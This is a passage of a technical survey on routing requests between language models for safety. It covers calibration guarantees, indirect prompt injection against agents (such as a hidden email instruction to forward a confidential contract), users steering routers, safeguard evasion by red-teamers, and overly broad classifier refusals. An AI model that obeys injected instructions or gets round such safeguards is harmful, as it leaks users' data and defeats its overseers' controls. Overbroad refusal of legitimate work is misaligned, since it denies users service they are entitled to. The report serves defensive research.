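This may help explain a result that looks bad for Uddin and colleagues. At a limit of 10%, their router exceeded the limit in seven of the 34 cases where it qualified (21%), and at a limit of 5% it did so in 36%. They tried 210 combinations of data set and tolerance, so those seven cases are only 3% of all attempts. That is consistent with 90% confidence, but an operator who has received a certificate will care more about the 21%.

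### If new requests are different

All these methods assume that the calibration requests and future requests come from the same source, in the same mixture. Such requests are called *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling old and new ones together would not change the statistics. New kinds of misuse break this assumption, and Bhatti and Vaddina found that the safest model can be different for held-out categories.

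To test such a change, Balaji applied a threshold certified on school mathematics to other tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations of model, test and predictor where the new test was harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the rate with no selection, so the predictor had become almost useless.

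How a service uses the predictor can also break the assumption. Balaji calibrated a threshold on single answers, then used the predictor to pick the best of 32. In three of four cases, the error rate among accepted answers was 12% to 52% above the target. A router that picks the lowest-risk model from a pool makes a similar choice, which is another reason to calibrate on the responses the complete router would return.

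### An average can hide a dangerous type

Even if the traffic never changes, a guarantee on average says nothing about any particular type of request. Here is an invented example:

| Request type | Requests | Harmful responses | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,600 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Chemistry | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |

The router meets a 1% limit on its overall harm rate while responding harmfully to one chemistry request in five. If chemistry grows from 4% to 12% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 2.6%, even though no model has changed.

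The strongest guarantee would hold for every individual request. *A note on conditional PAC-efficient reasoning in large language model routing* (Zeng and Jing, 2025) shows that this is nearly impossible without further assumptions. The router could use the cheaper model with a probability of at most α on almost every request where that model would fail, so it would have to recognise nearly every failure in advance. A guarantee for each type of request is feasible if the service defines the types beforehand and each is common enough.

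Certifying request types separately requires many more labels. To certify a failure rate of at most 1% for chemistry alone, the service needs 299 chemistry requests without a failure, or about 7,500 requests in total if it samples ordinary traffic. To certify ten types at once with 95% confidence overall, it needs 528 requests of each type without a failure.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested separate thresholds for different types of multiple-choice questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. When the mix of question types shifted, errors under a single threshold exceeded the limit for at least one type in up to 47% of trials. With separate thresholds, and a broader group's threshold as a backup, errors stayed within the limit in all 500 trials for two models on a science test. But the share of questions those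 models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the method either left every question unanswered or still exceeded the limit for some types.

Salem and colleagues required at least 30 calibration questions per type. Even if none of 30 cases fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, which is far too high for severe harms.

Some users can also lose more service than others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared AI decision tools across languages, with an error limit of 5%. When each language's threshold was based only on measured error, the error on new requests exceeded the limit about half the time. With 500 labels and certified thresholds, one tool could handle 24% of English requests but an average of only 6% in the other languages.

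### Repairs for changing traffic

If only the mixture of requests changes, the service can reweight its calibration results. In the chemistry example, a service that knew chemistry would grow to 12% of traffic could give its chemistry results three times the weight and predict the 2.6%. Uddin and colleagues point to a general version of this method, *weighted conformal prediction*, which requires the ratio of each kind of request's share of new traffic to its share of old traffic. The service can estimate these ratios from new requests without judging any responses, but errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. Reweighting can't help with kinds of requests missing from the calibration set.

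A router that sets a separate threshold for each type of request doesn't need to know the new mixture of types. It does need a list of types and a reliable way to recognise them, and the requests within each type must stay much the same. If people start wording chemistry questions more cunningly, for example, the old chemistry threshold is no longer valid.

Recalibration makes the fewest assumptions about what has changed, but it needs fresh labels. Kasa and colleagues found that reusing a cutoff on a different data set raised the failure rate, while recalibrating on the new data restored the guarantee every time. The service has to notice the change before it can recalibrate, and certifying a 1% failure rate again takes at least 299 new labeled cases. Until it has them, it should send the affected requests to a fallback or refuse them.

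Uddin and Bauer suggest *adaptive conformal inference*, which tightens the threshold after each failure and loosens it slightly after each success. This keeps the long-run failure rate near the target even if the traffic changes, but it requires prompt and accurate feedback on the responses. It also corrects the threshold only after failures have happened, which may be acceptable for wrong answers to mathematics problems but not for help with a biological weapon.

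The service has to assume that every request of an unforeseen kind will lead to harm. If it knows that at most 2% of future requests will be of new kinds, and that the rest will resemble the calibration set, a 1% bound on harm rises to about 3%. To meet a target of 0.1%, the service would have to know that fewer than one in 1,000 requests will be of new kinds, or refuse every request it doesn't recognise.

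## Dangers that arrive after the choice, and requests written to steer it

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account. A router that picks the agent's model from the opening request does so before most of the dangers appear. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's email:

1. The user sends the request, which is harmless.
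2. The router reads it and picks a model.
3. The model opens the inbox and reads the messages.
4. One message contains hidden instructions to forward a confidential contract to a stranger.
5. The model either ignores the instructions or sends the contract.

The router finishes at step 2, and the danger arrives at step 4. Researchers call this kind of attack an *indirect prompt injection*. The user's words are the same whether or not someone has planted instructions in the inbox, so analyzing the request cannot reveal the attack. The router can only pick the model that has best resisted such attacks on similar tasks.

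### What a perfect early choice is worth

Bhatti and Vaddina estimated the most that such a router could gain. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a 2024 test in which agents work on a user's task while the material they read contains hostile instructions. A run counts as harmful if the attack succeeds. In a pool of five configurations (models with or without a defence) and 949 scenarios, the best fixed choice had a harm rate of 2.3% and the perfect selector 0.5%, a difference of 1.8 percentage points. For two other attack methods, the difference was about half a point. They conclude that even a perfect choice made before the run would lower the harm rate on this test by only one to two points compared with the best fixed choice.

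One reason is that a single model is already much safer than the rest. In a larger pool of 28 configurations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a harm rate of 0.2%, and the next best had about 1%. Compared with always using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a router could reduce the harm rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. In the pool of five, a program could predict harm from the request quite well (AUROC 0.88), but the tuned router still sent every request to one model. It usually did the same on HELM's held-out categories.

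These are runs of older models, and nearly all of the evidence concerns one method of attack. Bhatti and Vaddina also found no agent data in which several models fail in complementary ways, so we can't learn from AgentDojo how a router would perform with such a pool. When they created such a pool by removing the safest configurations, headroom rose to 5.0 points. A router then reduced harm by 2.9 points compared with the best fixed model, but its task-completion rate was 6.5 points lower. They chose which configurations to remove using the test results, so the measured gain is probably too optimistic.

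A public competition provides some evidence on newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, almost never worked on Opus 4.5.

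This pattern suggests that most attacks that work on the safest model also work on the others, which would leave a router little to gain. Some attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 failed on other models, but attacks often failed even when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so some of those differences are luck. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the overlap.

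### Pairs of model and defence

Adding a defence reduced harm much more than a perfect router could. Bhatti and Vaddina report that, under one method of attack, GPT-4o's harm rate fell from 47.7% with no defence to 6.8% with the strongest one. They conclude that defences affect harm more than the choice of model does. That is true compared with routing, which could improve on a good fixed choice of model by only one or two points, but a service that replaced undefended GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have reduced harm even more.

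They also conclude that a pool should contain pairs of model and defence, which seems right either way. GPT-4o behaves so differently with a good defence than without one that a single harm rate for both would mislead a router. Three models, each with one of four defences or none, make 15 pairs. Each pair needs its own column in the table of harm labels, and its own usefulness score, since a defence may stop the agent from finishing legitimate work.

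A defence that stops one kind of attack can do little against another. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against attacks that corrupt the user's task instead of replacing it. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item, and the buyer's evidence cites a false refund policy. The agent still does its assigned job with the expected tools, but it refunds $1,074.99 instead of $899.99. Restricting the agent's tool calls lowered the attacks' success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. Detecting and removing suspicious text cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that named a new goal, but only to 12.1% for attacks that misstated the facts.

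It also matters whether software enforces a rule or the model merely reads it. Bhatti and Vaddina examined four policies, such as asking the user for confirmation or forbidding network access, and found no successful attacks in 130 runs under each. Only 10 of those runs had a close enough match without a policy to show that the policy had made a difference, and with so few runs the true attack success rate could be as high as 31%. The records contain no sign that software blocked anything, so the models may simply have read the policy and declined. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend, but did not test, rules that software enforces outside the model, where hostile text can't override them.

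### Switching models during a task

A router could also choose again during the run, after the agent has read the hostile text. Bhatti and Vaddina trained a program to predict harm from the run so far. Its AUROC rose from 0.72 just before the hostile text appeared to 0.81 once it was visible. But when they tested it on new methods of attack as well as new tasks, its AUROC was about 0.70 at both points. Waiting until the hostile text is visible seems to help mainly when the method of attack is familiar.

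Such a router is hard to test because researchers usually have only complete runs, each by a single model. They can't simulate a switch by joining model A's first ten steps to model B's steps from the eleventh onward, because B's later steps followed from its own first ten. If A opened an attachment that B never saw, the joined run would describe events that could not have happened.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how badly splicing fails. Gonuguntla stopped programming agents partway through a task, rebuilt their working environment and let either the same model or a different one continue. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. Only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the old recording still applied.

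Splicing also predicted the results badly, missing all three cases in which a switch led to a solution and predicting two successes that never happened. That is only five cases, and the small models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. Still, in about 1.4% of runs, a switch changed whether the agent solved the task. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that this is about as large as the whole AgentDojo headroom, so an error of that size could exceed any gain the router made.

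Newer models also do worse when they take over another model's work. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a cheap model start programming tasks and a stronger one finish them. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Switch, keeping the full history | 69.2% | 67.5% |
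| Switch, keeping only the edited files | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model from the start | 79.2% | 83.7% |

With the full history, the stronger model recovered less than half of the difference between the two. For the Claude pair, abandoning the cheap model's work and starting again would have solved more tasks and cost $0.90 per task instead of $1.61.

If safety works the same way, a cautious model that takes over halfway will be less safe than expected from its own record, because it inherits the other model's reasoning along with any hostile text. Deleting the history would remove that text, but not a backdoor that the first model had already written into a file. Restarting would remove both, but it couldn't undo an email that had already been sent. Neither Gonuguntla nor Ganz and colleagues measured harm, and Bhatti and Vaddina found no test of mid-task switching under attack. To run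 one, researchers would have to take live runs and continue them with each model, as Gonuguntla did.

### Routing each turn of a conversation

A chat service can choose a model again whenever the user sends a message. *MultiTurnRoute* describes a router that does this. It keeps a compact record of the conversation and learns how much of that record to use for each new message. Removing the earlier messages lowered the quality score by at least three points out of ten on 59% of the test turns from one collection of real conversations. The router matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3% lower cost than the best earlier router.

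The paper measures quality and cost, not harm, but a router with the same design could be trained on harm labels. It could then detect that "How much would an adult need?" came after a question about poison, and could move a conversation that becomes dangerous on its tenth turn to a more cautious model.

However, switching models costs money. A provider that has already processed a conversation can store the result and charge less for reading it again. At the Claude Sonnet prices that *MultiTurnRoute* cites, rereading a stored conversation of 20,000 tokens costs 0.6 cents, while having a new model at the same price read it for the first time would cost 6 cents. A router that weighs cost against safety will therefore tend to stay with the current model even when another would be safer.

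The new model may also behave differently than it would if it had handled the conversation from the start. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, the switch changed the second model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after GPT-5-nano, while GPT-5-nano did much better after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second model often seems to continue the pattern the first one set. A cautious model might likewise keep complying after a careless model has done so, though this experiment didn't test that.

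Khraishi and colleagues suggest testing a switch between models before using it, by giving old conversations to each candidate model and scoring its next reply. This works for a single reply but can't show how the user would respond. *MultiTurnRoute* therefore also tests routers with a simulated user who reads each reply and writes the next message. A safety test would need something similar, because users often rephrase a question after a refusal.

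Choosing again on every turn also creates more opportunities for error. If the router has an independent 5% chance of picking an unsafe model on each turn, a user has about a 64% chance of reaching one at least once over 20 turns.

### When users steer the router

The router mistakes described so far have been accidents, but a user who wants a harmful answer has a reason to cause them deliberately. Researchers have steered routers in experiments. We can work out the possible damage without knowing how the steering is done.

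Let *R* be the router's normal harm rate and *W* the worst-case rate, which is the harm rate if every request went to the worst model for it. If someone can push a share α of requests to the worst model for them, the harm rate becomes:

H = (1 − α)R + αW

The router loses its advantage over a best fixed model with harm rate *F* when H = F, which happens at:

α = (F − R) / (W − R)

In the three-model example from the first section, a router that always identifies the request type has a harm rate of 2.2%, and the best fixed model, B, has 7.6%. C is the worst model for types X and Y, and A is the worst for type Z, so W is 5.0 + 3.6 + 4.0 = 12.6%. The router therefore loses its advantage when α reaches 5.4/10.4, or about 52%. A router that identifies the type only 70% of the time has a normal harm rate of 4.9% and loses its advantage when α reaches about 35%.

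These figures assume that the steered requests are a random sample. Steering adds 8 points to the chance of a harmful response for a type X request and 17 points for a type Z request. Steering all of Z and two-thirds of Y, which is 40% of the traffic, would cancel the router's advantage. In practice, people who want harmful answers are the most likely to steer. They may send one request in 1,000, but if they all learn to steer, α is close to 100% for the requests that matter most.

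It would take less steering to cancel the router's gain in the HELM results than in this example. With two models and familiar categories, Bhatti and Vaddina's router had a harm rate about 2.7 percentage points below the best fixed model's. The worse model in each pair responded harmfully to about 45% of requests on average. By a rough calculation from these figures, steering one request in ten to the worse model would cancel the gain.

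A router is harder to steer when its choice depends less on the request. The tuned router on HELM gave its prediction for an individual request a weight of only λ. A predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so no wording can make that router choose a model whose average predicted harm is more than λ/(1 − λ) above the lowest average in the pool. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 11 percentage points, but such a low λ also blocks most of the useful switches.

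*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends that routers rely on information the application controls, such as the task type the calling program declares, and on fixed safety rules that user text can't relax. It also warns that learning from its own traffic gives attackers a slower way to influence a router. A service that retrains its router should therefore test the new version on a fixed set of dangerous requests that users can't add to.

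### A minimum standard for the pool

The most dependable remedy is to make sure that every model a request could reach is acceptable. Bhatti and Vaddina studied systems that choose between a cheap model and a stronger one, and calculated what would happen if someone forced every request onto the cheap model. They assumed that such steering was possible and didn't carry out an attack. In 12 of the 13 systems, the cheap model had special training to resist injections, and its harm rate stayed at zero. In the other system, which used Command-R-plus as the cheap model, the harm rate rose from 0.3% to 5.9% and the share of tasks completed fell from 71% to 30%.

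A service could set a maximum harm rate, τ, and admit a model only if it stays below τ on every type of request. The harm rate on those types could then never exceed τ, no matter how many requests someone steered or how the mix of requests changed. But the rule may exclude specialists, the models that make routing worthwhile. In the three-model example, a limit of 15% excludes A, which fails on 20% of Z requests but is by far the best model for X.

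| Pool | Router's harm rate | Worst-case rate | Share steered before B alone does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2.2% | 12.6% | 52% |
| B and C | 5.2% | 11.6% | 38% |
| A with a defence, B and C | 2.2% | 11.6% | 57% |

Removing A lowers the worst-case rate by only one point and more than doubles the router's normal harm rate. The last row shows the case where a defence cuts A's failures on Z from 20% to 12% and changes nothing else. A can then stay in the pool, which is another reason to judge pairs of model and defence.

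A real service would want a limit far below 15%, and a strict limit leaves little harm for a router to prevent. With a limit of 1%, the best fixed model would already be below the limit, so even a perfect router could prevent at most ten harmful responses per 1,000 requests. The service might still want a router to reduce cost or over-refusal, and the limit would keep that router's mistakes from doing much harm.

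No test can establish that a model is acceptable on every possible request. The service can test the types of request it knows about, but it should also have people try to break the model, because ordinary test requests will understate the risk. Even at the 0.5% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, someone who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time if the attempts were independent. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, and they call for defences in the surrounding system as well as safer models.

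The same standard applies to the fallback model. Bhatti and Vaddina used recorded runs to simulate a system that passed a task to a fallback model whenever the agent failed to flag hostile content. The fallback received 94% to 98% of the tasks, so the system was only about as safe as the fallback.

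## How deployed products switch models on safety grounds

Claude Fable 5, which falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, is the clearest example of a product that switches models for safety reasons. Anthropic released it in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and is open only to vetted partners. At launch, the classifiers that trigger the fallback covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's outputs to train a competing model.

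### How the cyber safeguard works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage check. A probe screens all traffic by reading Claude's internal activations. It passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. A service that buys access to a closed model couldn't copy the first stage, and each model needs its own trained probe. Anthropic needed a new one for Opus 4.8 when it invited the public to attack similar safeguards on that model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions smaller AI systems that detect risky tasks and outputs, but doesn't mention activations.

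The cyber safeguard rarely misses an undisguised attack. On ExploitBench, where a model tries to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1.9%. But the attempts involve only 41 flaws, so the uncertainty is greater.

The flag came after 27 turns on average, so Fable 5 could do a good deal of work before Opus 4.8 took over, and Opus 4.8 might benefit from that work. Anthropic gives no separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5 because, it says, the model performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 once the classifiers fire. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tests, but it ran those tests in a mode that blocked responses instead of switching models. Neither result measures how far Opus 4.8 could get by continuing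 Fable 5's work.

Evading the safeguard is difficult but possible. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could take up to 400 turns and rewind the conversation whenever the safeguard blocked it. The attacker completed 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks with Fable 5, and 57% with Opus 4.8 under that model's default safeguards. In the public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks, although participants couldn't rewind or automate their attacks through the developer interface. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way to get answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes complete several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably complete a long task.

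### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose someone using the Claude app asks Fable 5 to write an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the request takes this path:

1. The classifiers check the message and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. A hidden instruction on a web page could therefore trigger a switch even if the user typed nothing suspicious.
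2. If they flag it, Claude runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
3. The app shows a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it.
4. The conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back, in which case the original message may trigger another switch.

Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

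The developer interface doesn't switch models by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a program receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The developer can ask Anthropic to retry the request on its recommended fallback, or name up to three models to try in order. The response then shows which model answered. For about an hour after a switch, requests in that conversation normally go straight to the fallback, which avoids paying for another likely refusal.

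Only a safety refusal triggers this switch. If the fallback model is too busy, the program gets the original refusal, so a service that doesn't reserve enough capacity for the fallback will refuse more requests at peak times. Developers have to set up fallbacks separately for subagents, which are extra model calls that an agent makes while using its tools.

The fallback now depends on both the model and the subject. These are the switches that Anthropic's help pages describe for models up to Fable 5.1:

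| Model asked first | Hacking techniques | Biology and chemistry | Building frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch | No switch |

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that Opus 5's biology abilities fall short of Fable 5's on long research tasks that could create significant risk. Opus 5 can therefore take over biology requests from Fable 5, but some of its own hacking requests have to go to Opus 4.8. Smaller models have fallbacks too. Anthropic's developer page *Fallback credit* lists Sonnet 5 as the permitted fallback for Sonnet 5.5.

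Distillation doesn't fit neatly into the table. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the reasoning of Opus 5 and 5.5 outright. For Fable 5, Anthropic still lists distillation on the app's help page among the requests that may fall back. But in its developer documentation, it recommends no fallback for requests to reproduce a model's reasoning, so a developer who relies on the recommended fallbacks will get a refusal.

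### How often the switch is a false alarm

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, and Opus 4.8 answered 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests. Neither figure is a false-alarm rate, because both count harmless and dangerous requests together. But if one session in 1,000 were dangerous and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, at least 98% of the sessions that triggered them would be harmless.

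The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a switch "sometimes comically" broad. Anthropic had deliberately launched with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could release the model sooner. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar "safety margin" for hacking, where the classifiers flag probably harmless requests to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one.

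A fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify, because a user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *B* the damage avoided by stepping in when it is, and *K* the cost to the user when it isn't. Stepping in is worthwhile when:

p > K / (B + K)

Suppose *B* is 90 units of harm and an outright refusal harms a legitimate user by 10 units. The service should then refuse only if *p* is above 10%. If switching to a weaker model harms the user by 2 units and prevents as much damage as refusing, the service should switch whenever *p* is above about 2.2%. In practice, refusing may prevent more damage than switching, because the weaker model might help with the dangerous request.

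Anthropic has since widened the margin for hacking and narrowed it for biology. After Amazon researchers found a way around the hacking safeguard, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August, a retrained biology classifier reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Everyday health questions now trigger far fewer switches, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

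Anthropic charges for refusals in biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction even when the model has written nothing, which makes repeated attempts to get past the classifiers more expensive. It limits this charge to these categories because it measured few false alarms there as of September 2026. It does not charge for cyber refusals that come before any output, which suggests that harmless coding requests still trigger them fairly often.

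### The safeguard that Anthropic kept invisible

One of Fable 5's original safeguards was invisible to users. It covered requests that could help another company build frontier AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with interventions that made it less effective. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

After criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible within days of the launch. Flagged requests now switch to an Opus model with a notice, just as requests about hacking and biology do.

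In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reprinted, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could target it more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false alarms. It said a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand users who change their wording until the notice disappears. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see its safeguards.

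The argument for secrecy has some merit, but when the intervention is hidden, a user whose harmless request triggers it gets a worse answer without knowing why, and so doesn't know to appeal, rephrase the request or ask another model. A researcher testing Fable 5 might also mistake the weakened answers for its normal performance. A visible switch lets both see what happened.

### Why the fallback is a weaker model

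Anthropic's classifiers ask whether a request belongs to a restricted field, not whether Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 is more likely to respond harmfully to it. Anthropic chose the fallback for each field mainly because that model can do less damage there. The system card's hacking tests show how much less, using Mythos 5 to represent Fable 5 without its safeguards:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
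| Attempts that produced a working exploit for Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps towards a full exploit achieved on ExploitBench | 78% | 40% |
| Open-source targets where it found a more serious flaw | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Known software flaws reproduced on CyberGym | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. That is roughly true of building a working attack on Firefox, but Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore prevents much more damage on some hacking tasks than on others.

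The two models are almost equally likely to respond harmlessly to harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests across 16 policy areas, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of such requests and Opus 4.8 to 97.46% without a system prompt. In the Claude app, the figures were 98.51% and 98.79%. A router that compared only these rates would choose Opus 4.8 over a difference of about half a percentage point or less, and would not account for the much larger difference in what someone could do with a harmful response from each model.

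A table of yes-or-no harm labels leaves that difference out. The service can include it by comparing models on expected damage:

expected damage = chance of a harmful response × damage if it happens

Suppose Fable 5 would help with 2% of requests for a working exploit and the fallback with 3%. If each instance of help would do 100 units of damage from Fable 5 and 10 from the fallback, the expected damage per request is 2.0 units for Fable 5 and 0.3 for the fallback. A router that minimised the harm rate would choose Fable 5, even though its expected damage is nearly seven times as high.

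A fixed fallback needs much less data than a full router, but it can't take advantage of a model that is safer for reasons other than weakness. It also doesn't help with dangers that a weak model handles badly. For example, an agent that reads email needs a model that resists instructions hidden in the messages, and a less capable model may be more likely to obey them.

### How OpenAI's approach has changed

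OpenAI has switched models for two different reasons, the first of which was emotional distress. In 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist manipulation better. This is closer to choosing the safest model than Anthropic's fallback is, because OpenAI picked the model for how well it behaves. But OpenAI made the same choice for every flagged conversation and didn't forecast how each model would respond to a particular message.

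By October 2025, OpenAI planned to send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, so that help would arrive faster. A later OpenAI page describes how ChatGPT recognises risks that build up over a conversation and responds by calming the situation, withholding harmful details or suggesting safer alternatives. It is unclear whether the 2025 router is still in use.

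ChatGPT disclosed these switches less openly than the Claude app discloses its own. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained the system after strong reactions from GPT-4o users. Turley said that ChatGPT chose a model for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. A user who didn't ask might not have known that a different model had answered.

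OpenAI's second reason for switching models was hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model that the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (April 2026) reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding product, sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and displayed a notice. If an account was flagged repeatedly, all of its requests could be sent to the weaker model. The system closely resembles Anthropic's and drew similar complaints. Vaughan points to dozens of reports that legitimate programming work triggered the switch.

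With newer models, OpenAI relies more on extra checks and refusals. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI may pause a response for an additional safety check, then continue or withhold it. The user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but OpenAI says this control won't switch models silently. An account with many risky requests may temporarily face checks on everything it sends to the stronger models, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology. For developers, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes error messages and temporary loss of access, but no fallback model.

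GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can also become more cautious without switching to another model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained it to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system also includes classifiers that read activations.

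A service can include one model twice in its pool, once with its normal setting and once with its cautious one, just as it can include a model with and without a defence. Changing the setting avoids handing a half-finished task to a model that works differently. But the cautious version is just as capable as the normal one, so an attacker who gets past its refusals gets more capable help than a weaker fallback would give.

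### Rules for other people's models

The open-source vLLM Semantic Router lets operators build their own switching system. Small classifiers use the text of each request to identify its subject and detect signs of danger, such as an attempt to get round a model's safeguards. The operator's rules then send the request to a particular model or block it. Unlike Anthropic's cyber probe, the router doesn't require access to the answering model's activations, so the pool can include closed models.

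The router can carry out a rule such as "send chemistry questions to model B", but the operator needs evidence that B is the safer choice. An operator could use the router to copy Anthropic's fixed fallbacks, or to apply a list of the safest model for each kind of request. Either way, the router's classifiers have to recognise requests that look different from their training data.

### What switching does to tests

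Switching makes it harder to tell which system a test has measured. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing tool, normally sends a set of tasks to a model the tester names and scores the answers. If the tester names Claude Fable 5 and turns on automatic fallback, Opus 4.8 may write some of the answers, which would be refusals with fallback off.

The scoring rule can then change the result. Suppose Fable 5 answers 920 of 1,000 tasks and solves 80% of them, and the classifiers flag the other 80. If Opus 4.8 solves half of those, the three obvious ways to calculate a score give different results:

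| Treatment of flagged tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Count Opus 4.8's answers | 77.6% |
| Count refusals as failures | 73.6% |
| Leave flagged tasks out | 80.0% |

The first score measures the product with fallback, the second measures it without fallback, and the third measures Fable 5 on only the tasks it was allowed to finish. Tests of harmful requests usually count a refusal as a success, so classifiers that lower an ability score can also raise a safety score. A tester should therefore record which model produced each answer and report refusals separately. Ordinary error monitoring won't catch refusals, because Anthropic returns them as successful responses.

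The same settings may send a request through different models on different runs. Anthropic's recommended fallbacks can change, so a tester who wants a repeatable run should name the fallback. If the fallback is busy, the user may get a refusal instead of an answer. The interface also stores which model took over a conversation for about an hour, so a test that continues the same conversation may skip Fable 5.

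The same two models can also produce different answers to the same request depending on how the program receives the response. If the response is arriving word by word and a classifier interrupts Fable 5 partway through, the fallback model continues from the partial text. If the program is waiting for the whole response, the fallback model starts again without seeing that text.

The safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. During Fable 5's first two months, Anthropic made the frontier AI safeguard visible, replaced a cyber classifier, retrained the biology classifier and changed the biology fallback from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The new biology classifier reached Anthropic's own platform first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Two testers could therefore run the same requests on "Claude Fable 5" on the same day and test different systems.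 Anthropic describes its Fable 5 safety results as a snapshot from early June 2026. To make a result reproducible, a tester has to record the model's name, date, platform, system prompt and fallback settings.
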